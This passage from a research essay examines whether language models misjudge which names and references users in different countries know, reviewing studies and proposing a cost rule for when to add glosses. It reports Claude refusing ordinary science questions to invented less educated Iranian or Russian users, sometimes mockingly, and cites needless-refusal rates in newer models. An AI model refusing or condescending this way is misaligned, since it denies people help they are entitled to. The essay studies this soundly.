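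Equal scores could still hide a smaller bias, because each score combines items from different countries. Suppose Indian and US readers each marked ten American items and ten Indian ones as unfamiliar. A model catches 4 of the American items and 9 of the Indian ones for the Indian readers, and 7 and 6 for the US readers. Its recall is 0.65 for both groups, but it wrongly assumes that the Indian readers know six of the ten American items.

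The prompt also named the reader's country, so the test could not show whether GPT-4o assumes an American reader by default. A model could do equally well for India and the United States in this test and still misjudge what the reader in Chennai knows, because that reader never mentioned India. The Indian results come from eight people, who each read about 26 reviews. No Ethiopian readers took part, although a quarter of the reviews were of Ethiopian books.

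### Working backwards from difficulty to country

In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2026) reversed the task using the same data. They showed a model the passages that readers had found hard and asked it to rank India, Mexico and the United States by how likely people there were to struggle with them. They reasoned that a ranking of three countries is easier to score than an open-ended list and depends less on how a model words its answers. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models, Aya-23, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, running each prompt five times with the countries in random order.

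A ranking earned 1 point if the correct country came first, 1/2 if it came second and 1/3 if it came third. Random guessing would average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.61. Nearly all the models beat that score on average when given the passages that real readers had marked. GPT-4o did best when it saw what readers from one country, or one individual reader, had marked in a single review.

The models did little better than chance at guessing a reader's country from everything that reader had marked across all the reviews. This is surprising, since more evidence should make the country easier to guess. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a person's full set of difficulties looks less like a national stereotype than their difficulties with one review. That would fit the low agreement among readers, but the data covered only 50 people, so a modest advantage over chance would be hard to detect.

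The models also listed passages that imagined readers would find hard, as GPT-4o had in the first study, and then guessed the readers' country from those lists. The researchers expected this to be easier, because models trained on similar text should share the same stereotypes. It usually was easier for the three small models, but GPT-4o did better with real readers' passages from a single review than with any model's list, including its own. This suggests that GPT-4o had learned something about what real readers find hard that its own predictions did not fully reflect.

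The models' lists were more alike than real readers' marks, and models and readers each agreed more among themselves than with the other group. For example, every model listed "FDA", the US Food and Drug Administration, as hard even for users whose other answers suggested they knew American culture well. But the prompt described users only by country and taste in books, so the models could not recognise these users.

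A model can rank countries correctly without estimating familiarity accurately. In the earlier invented example, 40 per cent of Indian users and 10 per cent of US users don't know the American entities. If the groups are the same size, someone who doesn't know one of the entities is four times as likely to be from the Indian group. The imaginary model's estimates were 70 and 8 per cent, which would make that person almost nine times as likely to be from the Indian group. The model would still rank India above the United States and get full marks, despite overestimating the share of Indian users who don't know the entities by 30 percentage points.

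### Clues without cultural references

Researchers can also study what a model assumes about its audience by looking at which references it risks making. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) used the parlour game Dixit. One player gives a clue to a surreal picture, and the others try to pick it out from a set of five. The clue-giver scores only if some, but not all, of the others pick correctly.

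A reference that only some people will recognise makes a very useful clue in this game. One human player had a card showing a cloaked figure in a wintry scene and gave the clue "Let it go", after the song from the film *Frozen*. Three of the four other players identified the card. For the same card, Google's Gemma 3 gave the clue "Lost in wintry contemplation", and another model simply described a woman in a long blue cloak.

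The researchers compared human clues from 350 rounds of online play with 4,200 clues that six open models gave for the same cards. They used two Gemini models to rate how much cultural knowledge each clue required, after checking the Gemini ratings against those of five people on a sample. By this measure, 43 per cent of the human clues needed some cultural knowledge, compared with 3.9 per cent of the six models' clues. In a second prompt, the researchers asked the six models to think about how the other players would interpret the clue and to prefer figurative language. The models' clues became more figurative but contained hardly any more cultural references.

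A player who gives "Let it go" as a clue is betting that somebody at the table knows the song. The models almost never gave clues like this, which might mean that they underestimate what people know. But they were told nothing about the other players, and avoiding references is reasonable with strangers, even if it gives up an advantage in this game. The human players also chose their own cards, often with a clue already in mind, while the models were given theirs. The audience never varied, so the experiment can't show whether the models would treat players from India and the United States differently. The models were also fairly small (9 to 35 billion parameters), and larger ones may behave differently.

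A summary differs from a Dixit clue because the article already contains the names. A model that avoids references could still replace "Al Gore" with "a former US politician" or leave him out. Readers in Chennai would then understand the sentence easily, but readers in Ohio would lose a name they knew. A researcher who counted only glosses would miss both changes.

### What writers and translators choose to explain

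Before chatbots were widely used, *The ApposCorpus* (Kementchedjhieva, Lu and Tetreault, 2020) divided the task of explaining names into three decisions: whether a name needs an explanation, which facts to include and how to word them. Its example is a news story about Natalie Jaresko, a former finance minister of Ukraine, whom few people outside the country are likely to know. An earlier dataset included only names that writers had explained, so a program trained on it never had to make the first decision. ApposCorpus added roughly as many names that writers had left unexplained, using Wikipedia and news text in English, Spanish, German and Polish.

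ApposCorpus treats the writer's own choice about explaining a name as the correct answer. These choices show how professionals handle names, but not whether readers already knew the people named. A writer may also skip an explanation for another reason, such as having given one in an earlier paragraph. Each name comes with one writer's choice for one audience, whereas a test of epistemic prejudice needs to compare audiences.

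Translations come closer, because the same text has two audiences. In *PETra*, Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 pairs of sentences, mostly from TED talks and some from the European Parliament, in which translators had added or adapted background information. A translator might turn "President Carter" into "American President Carter", or add "former German Chancellor" after Angela Merkel's name for Arabic readers. Of the 3,754 changes they labelled, 992 concerned entities, and many of the others converted units or school systems. In *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation*, Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat (2023) had already built a system that writes such additions. They found that the additions made a question-answering system more accurate, but this does not show that they help readers.

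A researcher could ask a current model to write for readers of each language and compare its explanations with the translators'. Agreement would show that the model follows professional practice. But translators also guess what readers know, and they may overestimate how many people share their knowledge, as the Hong Kong students did. A reader's language is also only a rough guide to their country, since people in both Madrid and Mexico City read the same Spanish translation.

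### An adequate test

A better test would first measure what people know, using large, representative samples in several countries. If 60 per cent of a population knows who Gore is, an estimate from a random sample of eight people has a margin of error of about 34 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a sample of 1,000. Researchers should also record region, education, age at migration and use of chatbots, so that they can analyse chatbot users separately.

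The survey should test what people know instead of relying on what they say they know. Psychologists who study overclaiming mix invented items into their questions to see how often people claim to recognise them. For names, a short multiple-choice question would also work, such as whether Gore was a politician, a singer or a chemist.

The survey should ask respondents in every country about entities from all the countries, so that Indian and US respondents both answer about Indian, American and, say, Brazilian names. Each country's list should range from names known around the world to names known mainly at home. Researchers could then calculate the signed error for each combination of user country and entity country, and run the swap test with real shares instead of invented ones. The test needs more names than Gore and Subbulakshmi because any one name may be unusual.

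Researchers have run large comparisons of this kind on other subjects. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared models' estimates with a survey of 90 societies and found that the estimated differences between societies were only about half as large as those in the survey. If familiarity followed the same pattern, a model might estimate that 70 per cent of Indian users and 30 per cent of US users know the Indian entities, instead of the invented shares of 90 and 10 per cent. It would then explain Indian names too often to Indian users and not often enough to US users.

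*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) used a survey of 125 countries to test how well models estimate what people think their fellow citizens believe. The models' errors were larger in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet, though these two factors explained at most about a quarter of the variation. These results may not hold for names, but they show that comparing models' estimates with survey data across many countries is practical and can uncover errors that an experiment in three countries would probably miss.

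Researchers should ask models the same questions under three conditions: with the user's country stated, with an indirect cue such as the name of a local shop, and with no cue. Poor estimates when the country is stated would suggest that the model is wrong about what people there know. Estimates that are good when the country is stated but worse when it isn't would suggest that the model fails to infer where the user is from. Saha and colleagues tested only the first condition, and only on a model that is now several generations old, so researchers should also test current models. They should also word each prompt in several ways.

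Researchers should score a model's stated estimates of familiarity separately from the explanations in its ordinary answers. To get an estimate, they might ask what share of adults in southern India could understand a mention of Gore. To test ordinary answers, they would ask the model to summarize an article, without mentioning explanations in the prompt, and record whether each name appears alone, appears with an explanation, is replaced by a description, or is left out. The article should not explain the names, because the model might copy those explanations.

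There are good reasons to expect the two scores to differ. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* reports such a gap for units of measurement, and two experiments from October 2026 found one in role-play. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who had never heard of some obscure products and organisations. Each real name, such as the supplement psyllium husk, had a similar invented counterpart, in this case "Psyllyer humb". In a check on two models, the characters never claimed to know a real item they had been told was unfamiliar. Yet in the main experiment, with five Gemini and GPT-5.6 models, the characters rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale.

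The models' own knowledge apparently influenced the ratings, although the real names may also have sounded better. Ratings from people who didn't know the items would help separate the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues had none.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested models playing characters in 480 scenes that contained information the characters could not have. Most of the 11 open models could say correctly what a character had perceived, but they often wrote lines that used speech the character could not hear, at a rate 72 percentage points above what guessing would explain. Five of six proprietary models rarely did this, although two of them became less reliable when the format of the scene changed. A model writing for the reader in Chennai could fail in the same way, because it knows who Gore is and the reader may not.

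Readers should also judge the finished summaries. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 wrote explanations for people with different levels of education. Its explanations suited the intended level only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those put together by ordinary people. Participants also rated whether an explanation told them anything new and whether it connected with what they already knew. Readers could answer the same two questions about a gloss. If a reader in Chennai learns nothing new from the explanation of Subbulakshmi, it was unnecessary for them, but they needed more explanation if they still can't say why Gore appears in the summary.

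Finally, people should make the same estimates as the models, including estimates about other countries, which the experiments at Columbia and in Hong Kong left out. If people made the same errors, the models' errors would still lead to unsuitable explanations, but researchers would have less reason to attribute them to something specific to language models.

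## Whether the misjudgement disadvantages non-Western users

If a chatbot explains who Al Gore is to readers in Chennai who already know, they lose a second or two. An error like that may do no real harm, so anyone who claims that such errors put non-Western users at a disadvantage has to defend four premises:

1. Models misjudge familiarity more for culturally distant users, whose culture is far from the one the model assumes by default.
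2. The misjudgement changes the answers these users get.
3. The changed answers are worse for them.
4. The loss falls mainly on non-Western users.

The premises also have to be causally linked. A model might misjudge what users in India know and also give them worse answers, but for an unrelated reason. No published experiment appears to test the whole causal chain, and most address only one premise.

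Evidence for the first premise is mixed. When models can't tell where a user lives, they often answer as though the user were in the United States or another Western country. A model that also assumed users know what Americans know would make its largest errors about people whose knowledge differs most from Americans'. But when the prompt named the readers' country, GPT-4o was about equally accurate at predicting what Indian, Mexican and US readers would find hard. The premise is therefore more plausible for users who haven't said where they are from.

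### Labels that change the answer

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the second premise in *Native Design Bias*, using assumptions about a user's English. They collected 12,519 prompts from 124 people around the world, most of whom reported advanced English, and gave the prompts to five models from 2024 or earlier. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, rating food reviews and writing an article from its title.

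Without any label, the differences between native and non-native speakers were small and didn't all favour native speakers. On questions with a definite right answer, GPT-4o was correct 94 per cent of the time for native speakers and 93 per cent for non-native speakers. On food reviews it did better for non-native speakers (84 per cent, against 77 for native speakers), partly because it read native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended. All five models also did slightly better for non-native speakers on the writing tasks overall.

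Reusens and colleagues then told the models whether each writer was a native speaker. On the questions with a definite answer, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 88 per cent for native speakers and 63 per cent for non-native speakers. When the labels were false, it scored 63 per cent for native speakers labelled non-native and 87 per cent for non-native speakers labelled native.

The label alone therefore changed Sonnet's answers, as the second premise requires. But Sonnet answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, which has little to do with what the user knows. Claude 3 Haiku lost marks for explaining its choice when it was asked only to choose. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed. Tests in which a first name was the only cue have also often shown no difference in advice, so an assumption may affect answers when the prompt states it but not when the model has to infer it.

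### Science questions from invented users

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024; presented at AAAI 2026). The researchers compared how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of an invented user before each question. They used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

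The biographies varied the user's English, education and country. Dr Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and Dr Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei, from a Russian village, also had little schooling and writes in broken English. To compare countries, the researchers adapted the online biographies of real PhD students, changed the names and universities, and wrote matching versions for less educated users.

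On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On SciQ, the declines were clearest for Claude, and GPT-4's were too small to be significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions answered correctly in the country comparison, averaged over a male and a female biography.

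| Model and user's education | No biography | United States | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, less educated | 96.2 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3, less educated | 88.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, less educated | 95.6 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, highly educated | 95.6 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 95.5 |

The user's country made a large difference only in Claude, and mainly for less educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about as badly for less educated Americans as for less educated Iranians. Claude was at least as accurate for highly educated Chinese users as it was when given no user biography, and on TruthfulQA it was more accurate (about 82 per cent, against 78). These results fit a penalty for low education better than a general penalty for being non-Western, although in Claude being non-Western clearly made the penalty for low education larger.

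Claude refused to answer 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8 per cent from highly educated foreign users, 3.0 per cent from less educated Americans and 3.6 per cent when the question came with no user biography. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users slightly less often than it refused questions with no biography. Claude withheld answers about nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks from less educated users from Iran or Russia, but gave them to other users.

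Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of those to less educated users and under 1 per cent of those to highly educated ones. If the higher rate held for the foreign users, about one in twenty of their questions received a condescending refusal. Some of the mockery was aimed at Jimmy, who is not foreign. One reply opens "Well shucks" and mentions car repair and whittling, which are his hobbies.

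### Why a worse answer may have another cause

None of these scores measures a model's judgement of what the user already knows. One SciQ question asks which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. The answer is "nuclear" whatever the user knows. Underestimating the user might lead a model to explain the word, but it should not change which option the model chooses.

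Some of Claude's replies suggest that it was playing the character in the biography. One began with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English" and then described what people do "in my village". Playing a character such as Alexei could well lead the model to get a biology question wrong. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest other causes, including biases in the training data and human raters who reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

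One refusal does look like a judgement about knowledge. Claude told a user that the question's terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It assumed the user didn't know the terms and withheld the answer for that reason, when it could have explained them.

The wording of a request can also lower the quality of the answer even when the model assumes nothing about the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at controlled levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They scored five aspects of each request, such as vocabulary and spelling, on a four-point scale. For most aspects, a one-point improvement was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. By comparison, answers from a model ten times larger scored about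 0.21 points higher.

Requests with poor content or spelling suffered most, perhaps because they were harder to understand. This would disadvantage many non-native speakers, but better estimates of which names they know would not fix it.

### Newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts described the user as a Black, Singaporean or White man, while others gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

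Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White, but 1.8 points less often for Singaporeans. It almost always complied when the instructions were in Singlish. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and in most of the others Gemma replied with something like a request for the full prompt.

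Dialect can still hurt accuracy when the question itself is written in dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models were less accurate on test questions rewritten in several non-standard varieties of English, with the largest drop in Singaporean English.

How often newer models refuse depends heavily on the subject and the model. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06 per cent of medical questions across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 17.9 per cent of political prompts that came with a user's biography, and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 per cent. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that needless refusals depended more on the model than on the persona in the prompt. It also found that newer model families mostly refused less, though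 Gemma was an exception. These results do not show whether current models still withhold ordinary science from a less educated Iranian user.

### What users might lose

If a model misjudges what users already know, it could harm them in several ways, and the evidence for each is different. The most obvious harm is that the model doesn't explain a reference the user finds unfamiliar. No experiment seems to have measured how often this happens in chatbots' answers. Readers did mark many unfamiliar references in book reviews, but those reviews were written by people, not chatbots.

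The opposite harm is having one's own culture explained needlessly. *InsideOut* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. Five models wrote interview scripts set in ten cultures, and GPT-4o took an outsider's point of view in only 6.5 per cent of its scripts about the United States. All five models took an outsider's view more often when writing about less represented cultures. A model that writes about Carnatic music as an outsider will probably explain who Subbulakshmi was to people who grew up with her songs.

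Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found something similar when people wrote with a model's help. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model's instructions didn't mention the writer's country.

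Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those who had suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. One of their essays mentioned "traditional Indian breakfast items", a phrase better suited to a foreign reader. Essays about biryani written with suggestions had fewer details such as regional styles and side dishes, and more words like "rich" and "aromatic".

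The suggestions also made Indian and American writing more alike. The average similarity between an Indian's and an American's essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier identified a writer's country correctly 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Indians moved further towards Americans' unaided style than Americans did towards Indians' unaided style.

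GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. These are poor guesses about an Indian writer's tastes, but they don't show that the model treated the writer as unfamiliar with Diwali. The suggestions' effect on what people chose to write about was also uncertain. Five of the 36 Indians who received suggestions wrote about Christmas, as did three of the 24 who didn't.

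Condescension, unlike needless explanation, lies in a reply's tone. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of ten varieties of English rated replies to messages in their own variety. On average, they rated GPT-3.5's replies to the eight varieties other than standard American and British English as 15 per cent more condescending than its replies to those two. Replies to Jamaican and Singaporean English were rated worst, but replies to Irish and Scottish English were affected too. Each group rated only replies to its own variety, so some of the gap may reflect different standards. The raters also found replies to varieties other than standard American English about 10 per cent more respectful, which is hard to reconcile with simple disdain.

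A model may also simplify its answer because it assumes the user knows little. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had four models explain mathematics and science problems to invented Indian and American students. In one example, Qwen 2.5-32B explained an electrical circuit to two of the Indian students. It wrote that a high-income student at an Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), one of the country's most selective colleges, could be assumed to understand basic physics. For a disabled, low-income student from a rural area and a state college, it started by explaining what a lamp and a capacitor do. Both explanations had the same length limit, and the second used up its space on the basics before reaching the harder steps.

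This is close to under-attribution, since the model used the students' backgrounds to infer what they knew, without any record of their work. However, Gupta and colleagues measured complexity with formulas based largely on word and sentence length, and no students read the explanations. Some students might have learned more from the simpler version.

Finally, users may have to work to correct the model. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indians changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 per cent of tasks and Americans in 59.4 per cent. The researchers report this difference as significant, but they tested it on 100 resamples of the same essays, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The resamples varied enough that a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

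Indians accepted 25 per cent of suggestions and Americans 19 per cent, but Indians gained less speed from each one they accepted. Indians with suggestions still finished their tasks 35 per cent faster than those without, compared with 30 per cent faster for Americans. Any extra work Indians had to do didn't cancel the time they saved.

A model is harder to correct if it gives little weight to what the user says. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, an informal test, altered the internal activations of Llama-2-13b-chat, an old model, to change its estimate of the user's education. When the user corrected an arithmetic mistake, the model accepted the correction 99.5 per cent of the time if the user was treated as educated and 64 per cent if treated as uneducated. This resistance helped users treated as uneducated when they were wrong, because the model then dropped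 its correct answer 39 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for users treated as educated.

### Who bears the loss

Even if the misjudgement does disadvantage some users, "non-Western" may be the wrong description of them. Irish and Scottish speakers got condescending answers, Jimmy the Texan got mocking ones, and highly educated Chinese users got answers as good as anyone's. Education and fluency in standard English often seem to matter at least as much as coming from a Western country.

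Differences within a country can be larger than differences between countries. When GPT-4o-mini explained problems from India's engineering entrance exam in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the average school-grade level of its explanations was:

| Student's income | Indian students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.11 | 11.23 |
| Low | 10.68 | 10.62 |

Income made a difference of 0.43 grades in India and 0.61 in the United States, while country made a difference of about 0.1 at either income level. Models also tended to give simpler explanations to rural students and to Indians schooled in Hindi or a regional language, even though every prompt was in English. The average effect of schooling language was small, but at the IITs the gap between students schooled in English and other students reached 2.6 grades in some comparisons. Caste and race mostly made no significant difference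 by themselves.

When a model misjudges what users are familiar with, an engineer in central Chennai who reads the American press may lose very little, while someone from a village in the same state who went to a Tamil-language school may lose much more.

Western users also meet references they don't know. In the book-review experiment, US readers had trouble with reviews of Indian books almost as often as Indian readers did with reviews of American ones. Anyone who reads about another country will sometimes need explanations, and a model could misjudge which ones an American needs as easily as which ones an Indian needs.

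But people don't meet foreign references equally often. Suppose that over a month a user in Chennai asks for summaries that mention 20 American names, and a user in Ohio asks for summaries that mention two Indian ones. If the Chennai user knows 60 per cent of the American names and the Ohio user knows 10 per cent of the Indian ones, as in the earlier invented example, the Chennai user doesn't know eight names and the Ohio user doesn't know about two. A model that failed to explain a third of the unfamiliar names to each user would leave the Chennai user with nearly three unexplained names and the Ohio user with fewer than one. The Chennai user would be worse off even though the model was equally good at spotting what each of them didn't know. The disadvantage would come from how much English-language text is about the United States, not from epistemic prejudice.

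## What a model should do when it is unsure what the user knows

When a model can't tell whether a user in Chennai has heard of Al Gore, it should decide whether to explain who he is based on how likely the user is to know and how bad an unnecessary or missing explanation would be for the user.

### The rule for adding a gloss

Let *p* be the chance that the user knows the entity, *M* the cost of a missing explanation and *R* the cost of a redundant one. A gloss is redundant only if the user already knows the entity, so adding one has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Leaving it out does harm only if the user doesn't know the entity, so that has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *M*. The model should therefore explain when

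*p* × *R* < (1 − *p*) × *M*, or equivalently *p* < *M* / (*M* + *R*).

Suppose a missing explanation is four times as bad as a redundant one, so that *M* = 4 and *R* = 1. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.8, as in the earlier examples. The model should explain who Gore is, even to a user who probably knows, unless the probability that the user knows is above 80 per cent.

A wrong estimate does damage only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and the damage can differ a great deal:

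- The true *p* is 0.9, but the model estimates 0.5 and adds a gloss. The expected cost is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Leaving the gloss out would have cost 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.
- The true *p* is 0.3, but the model estimates 0.9 and adds nothing. The expected cost is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A gloss would have cost 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

Under-attribution adds 0.5 to the loss in the first example, and over-attribution adds 2.5 in the second. Whenever the model makes the wrong choice, the extra loss is (*M* + *R*) times the distance between the true *p* and the threshold.

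These values are assumed, and real ones would vary. A missing explanation matters more if the whole article is about Gore than if it mentions him once. Redundant explanations may matter more when they are repeated. One needless gloss takes a second to read, but someone who keeps reading explanations of singers they grew up with may find the chatbot condescending. If *R* rose to 4, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and the model should stop explaining Gore to a group in which 60 per cent know him. Shorter glosses raise the threshold. If a gloss of two extra words reduced *R* to 0.25, the model should explain anything with a *p* below 0.94.

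### The options

A model can also ask the user, wait for a request or follow a stored preference. Each option depends on different information.

| Option | What the model needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same short gloss for everyone | Which names a broad audience may not know | Many readers get explanations they don't need |
| A gloss adapted to presumed culture | Where the user comes from and what people there know | The model misplaces the user, or the user isn't typical |
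| A question to the user | Whether the answer would change what it writes | The question costs more effort than it saves |
| An explanation on request | Almost nothing in advance | The user doesn't ask |
| Preferences set by the user | How a general instruction applies to a particular name | The user never sets them, or they are too vague |

The earlier invented figures allow a comparison of the two kinds of gloss. In that example, 90 per cent of Indian users know the Indian entities and 60 per cent know the American ones, while the shares for US users are 10 and 90 per cent. With *M* = 4, *R* = 1 and equal numbers of Indian and American names, the average expected cost per name is:

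| Names the model explains | Indian users | US users |
|---|---|---|
| All names | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Only Indian names, as if for an American | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Only American names, as if for an Indian | 0.50 | 2.25 |

A model that always recognised the user's culture would serve both US and Indian users better than one that explained everything. But wrong guesses can do a lot of harm, especially when the model takes an American for an Indian. Adapting to the user's culture works better than explaining everything only if the model misidentifies fewer than one in eight US users and fewer than one in three Indian users. A model that has only a name to go on may well exceed these limits, so explaining everything briefly is a sensible choice when cues are weak.

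### Explanations in translation

Predicting what an individual reader knows is hard, so Han and colleagues built a translation system that gives everyone nearly the same explanations, using a rule based on the name being translated. The system explains a name if a public database links it directly to a country where the original language is spoken and its Wikipedia page is more prominent in that language than in English. It skips names with Wikipedia pages in more than 250 languages, on the assumption that they are famous everywhere.

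Translators rated the system's additions to English versions of Polish quiz questions. Its decisions about what to explain averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (necessary). The translators objected to obvious additions such as "Warsaw, the capital of Poland". Some explanations also used unfamiliar terms. The system described the town of Sejny as a "city and urban gmina of Poland", but few English readers would know that "gmina" is a Polish term for a municipality.

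The translators preferred longer explanations. They gave one or two added words a quality score of 0.63, a phrase 0.82, and a footnote of one to three sentences 0.95. But when Han and colleagues gave the same additions to a question-answering program, the phrase helped most. This result can't settle which length suits readers, who may get bored or feel patronised, but it does suggest that a good explanation can be short, such as "river in France and Belgium" for the Sambre.

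This system gives everyone reading in English the same explanation, whether they live in Ohio or Chennai. Culturally Yours, a reading assistant that Pandey and colleagues presented in 2025, instead uses the reader's culture to choose which references to point out at first, then adjusts as the reader uses it. Its first choices may often be wrong, as GPT-4o's predictions were in the book-review experiment by Saha and colleagues. An assistant can correct such mistakes as it learns from its reader, but someone who wants a single summary gets only the first guess.

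### Asking the user

Models seldom ask users clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which one person taught, comforted or tried to persuade another, and had GPT-3.5 write its own reply at each of that person's turns. On average, GPT-3.5 asked clarifying or follow-up questions, or gave acknowledgements such as "I see", 77.5 per cent less often than people did. English teachers, for example, asked for clarification in 3.8 per cent of their turns, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6 per cent.

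Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues partly blame preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly, but their results for a Mistral model are mixed. After this training, follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations fell from 20 to 16 per cent of turns, while acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 per cent. A prompt designed to close the gap between models and people raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions in these conversations from 11 to 42 per cent of turns, overshooting the human rate of 28 per cent.

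Real chat logs show a similar pattern. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of ChatGPT and Bing Chat clarified something in 6 per cent of their turns, and the chatbots in 2 per cent. In a third dataset, human assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of turns. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that human assistants would ask for clarification much more often. A clearer difference is that the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. A model that explained every name in a summary would also be saying more instead of asking.

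Newer models still tend to answer before asking for missing details. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed details from real requests, so they knew what was missing. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in response to fewer than 11 per cent of underspecified requests. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports the same tendency in ten models, which also handled unclear or contradictory replies from users poorly.

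Training can change this. After Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5 to prefer questions that drew out useful information, it obtained missing details for over 88 per cent of vague requests and did not start asking needlessly about complete ones. But the user was a program that answered every relevant question, and the missing details were things a user can easily state, such as a budget or a purpose. It is harder for users to say which names they will recognise in an article they have not read.

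Even a model that is good at asking shouldn't always ask. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using decision theory to choose when to ask, and the quantities in the gloss rule show how this could work. Suppose a question places a burden *Q* on the user and the answer removes all doubt. Asking is then worthwhile only if *Q* is smaller than both *p* × *R* and (1 − *p*) × *M*, the expected burdens of explaining and not explaining without asking first. With *M* = 4 and *R* = 1, the smaller of the two is never more than 0.8. Few questions about a single name are therefore worth asking, because the question would have to be less trouble than reading one needless gloss.

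Asking users what they know is easier to justify when one question covers many names. If an article mentions 20 American politicians and the user has a 60 per cent chance of knowing each, explaining them all would give the user an average of 12 explanations they don't need. Asking "Do you follow American politics?" might be as much of a nuisance as two unneeded explanations, and the answer might let the model leave most of the explanations out. It would still leave some doubt about whether the user knows obscure senators.

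Questions can also affect how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the answers they received and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had addressed. The answers they received matched their stated preferences, so this match, as well as the questions, may have made them more confident. Either way, a user in Chennai who has just told a chatbot what they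 know may be less inclined to ask about an unexplained name, which would make their silence even weaker evidence that they had understood.

When a model asks where someone grew up, it is also asking for personal information. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues warn that more questions from chatbots could lead people to reveal sensitive details unintentionally. A model can learn what it needs without asking about nationality by using a question such as "Would you like the American names explained?"

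### Explanations on request and stated preferences

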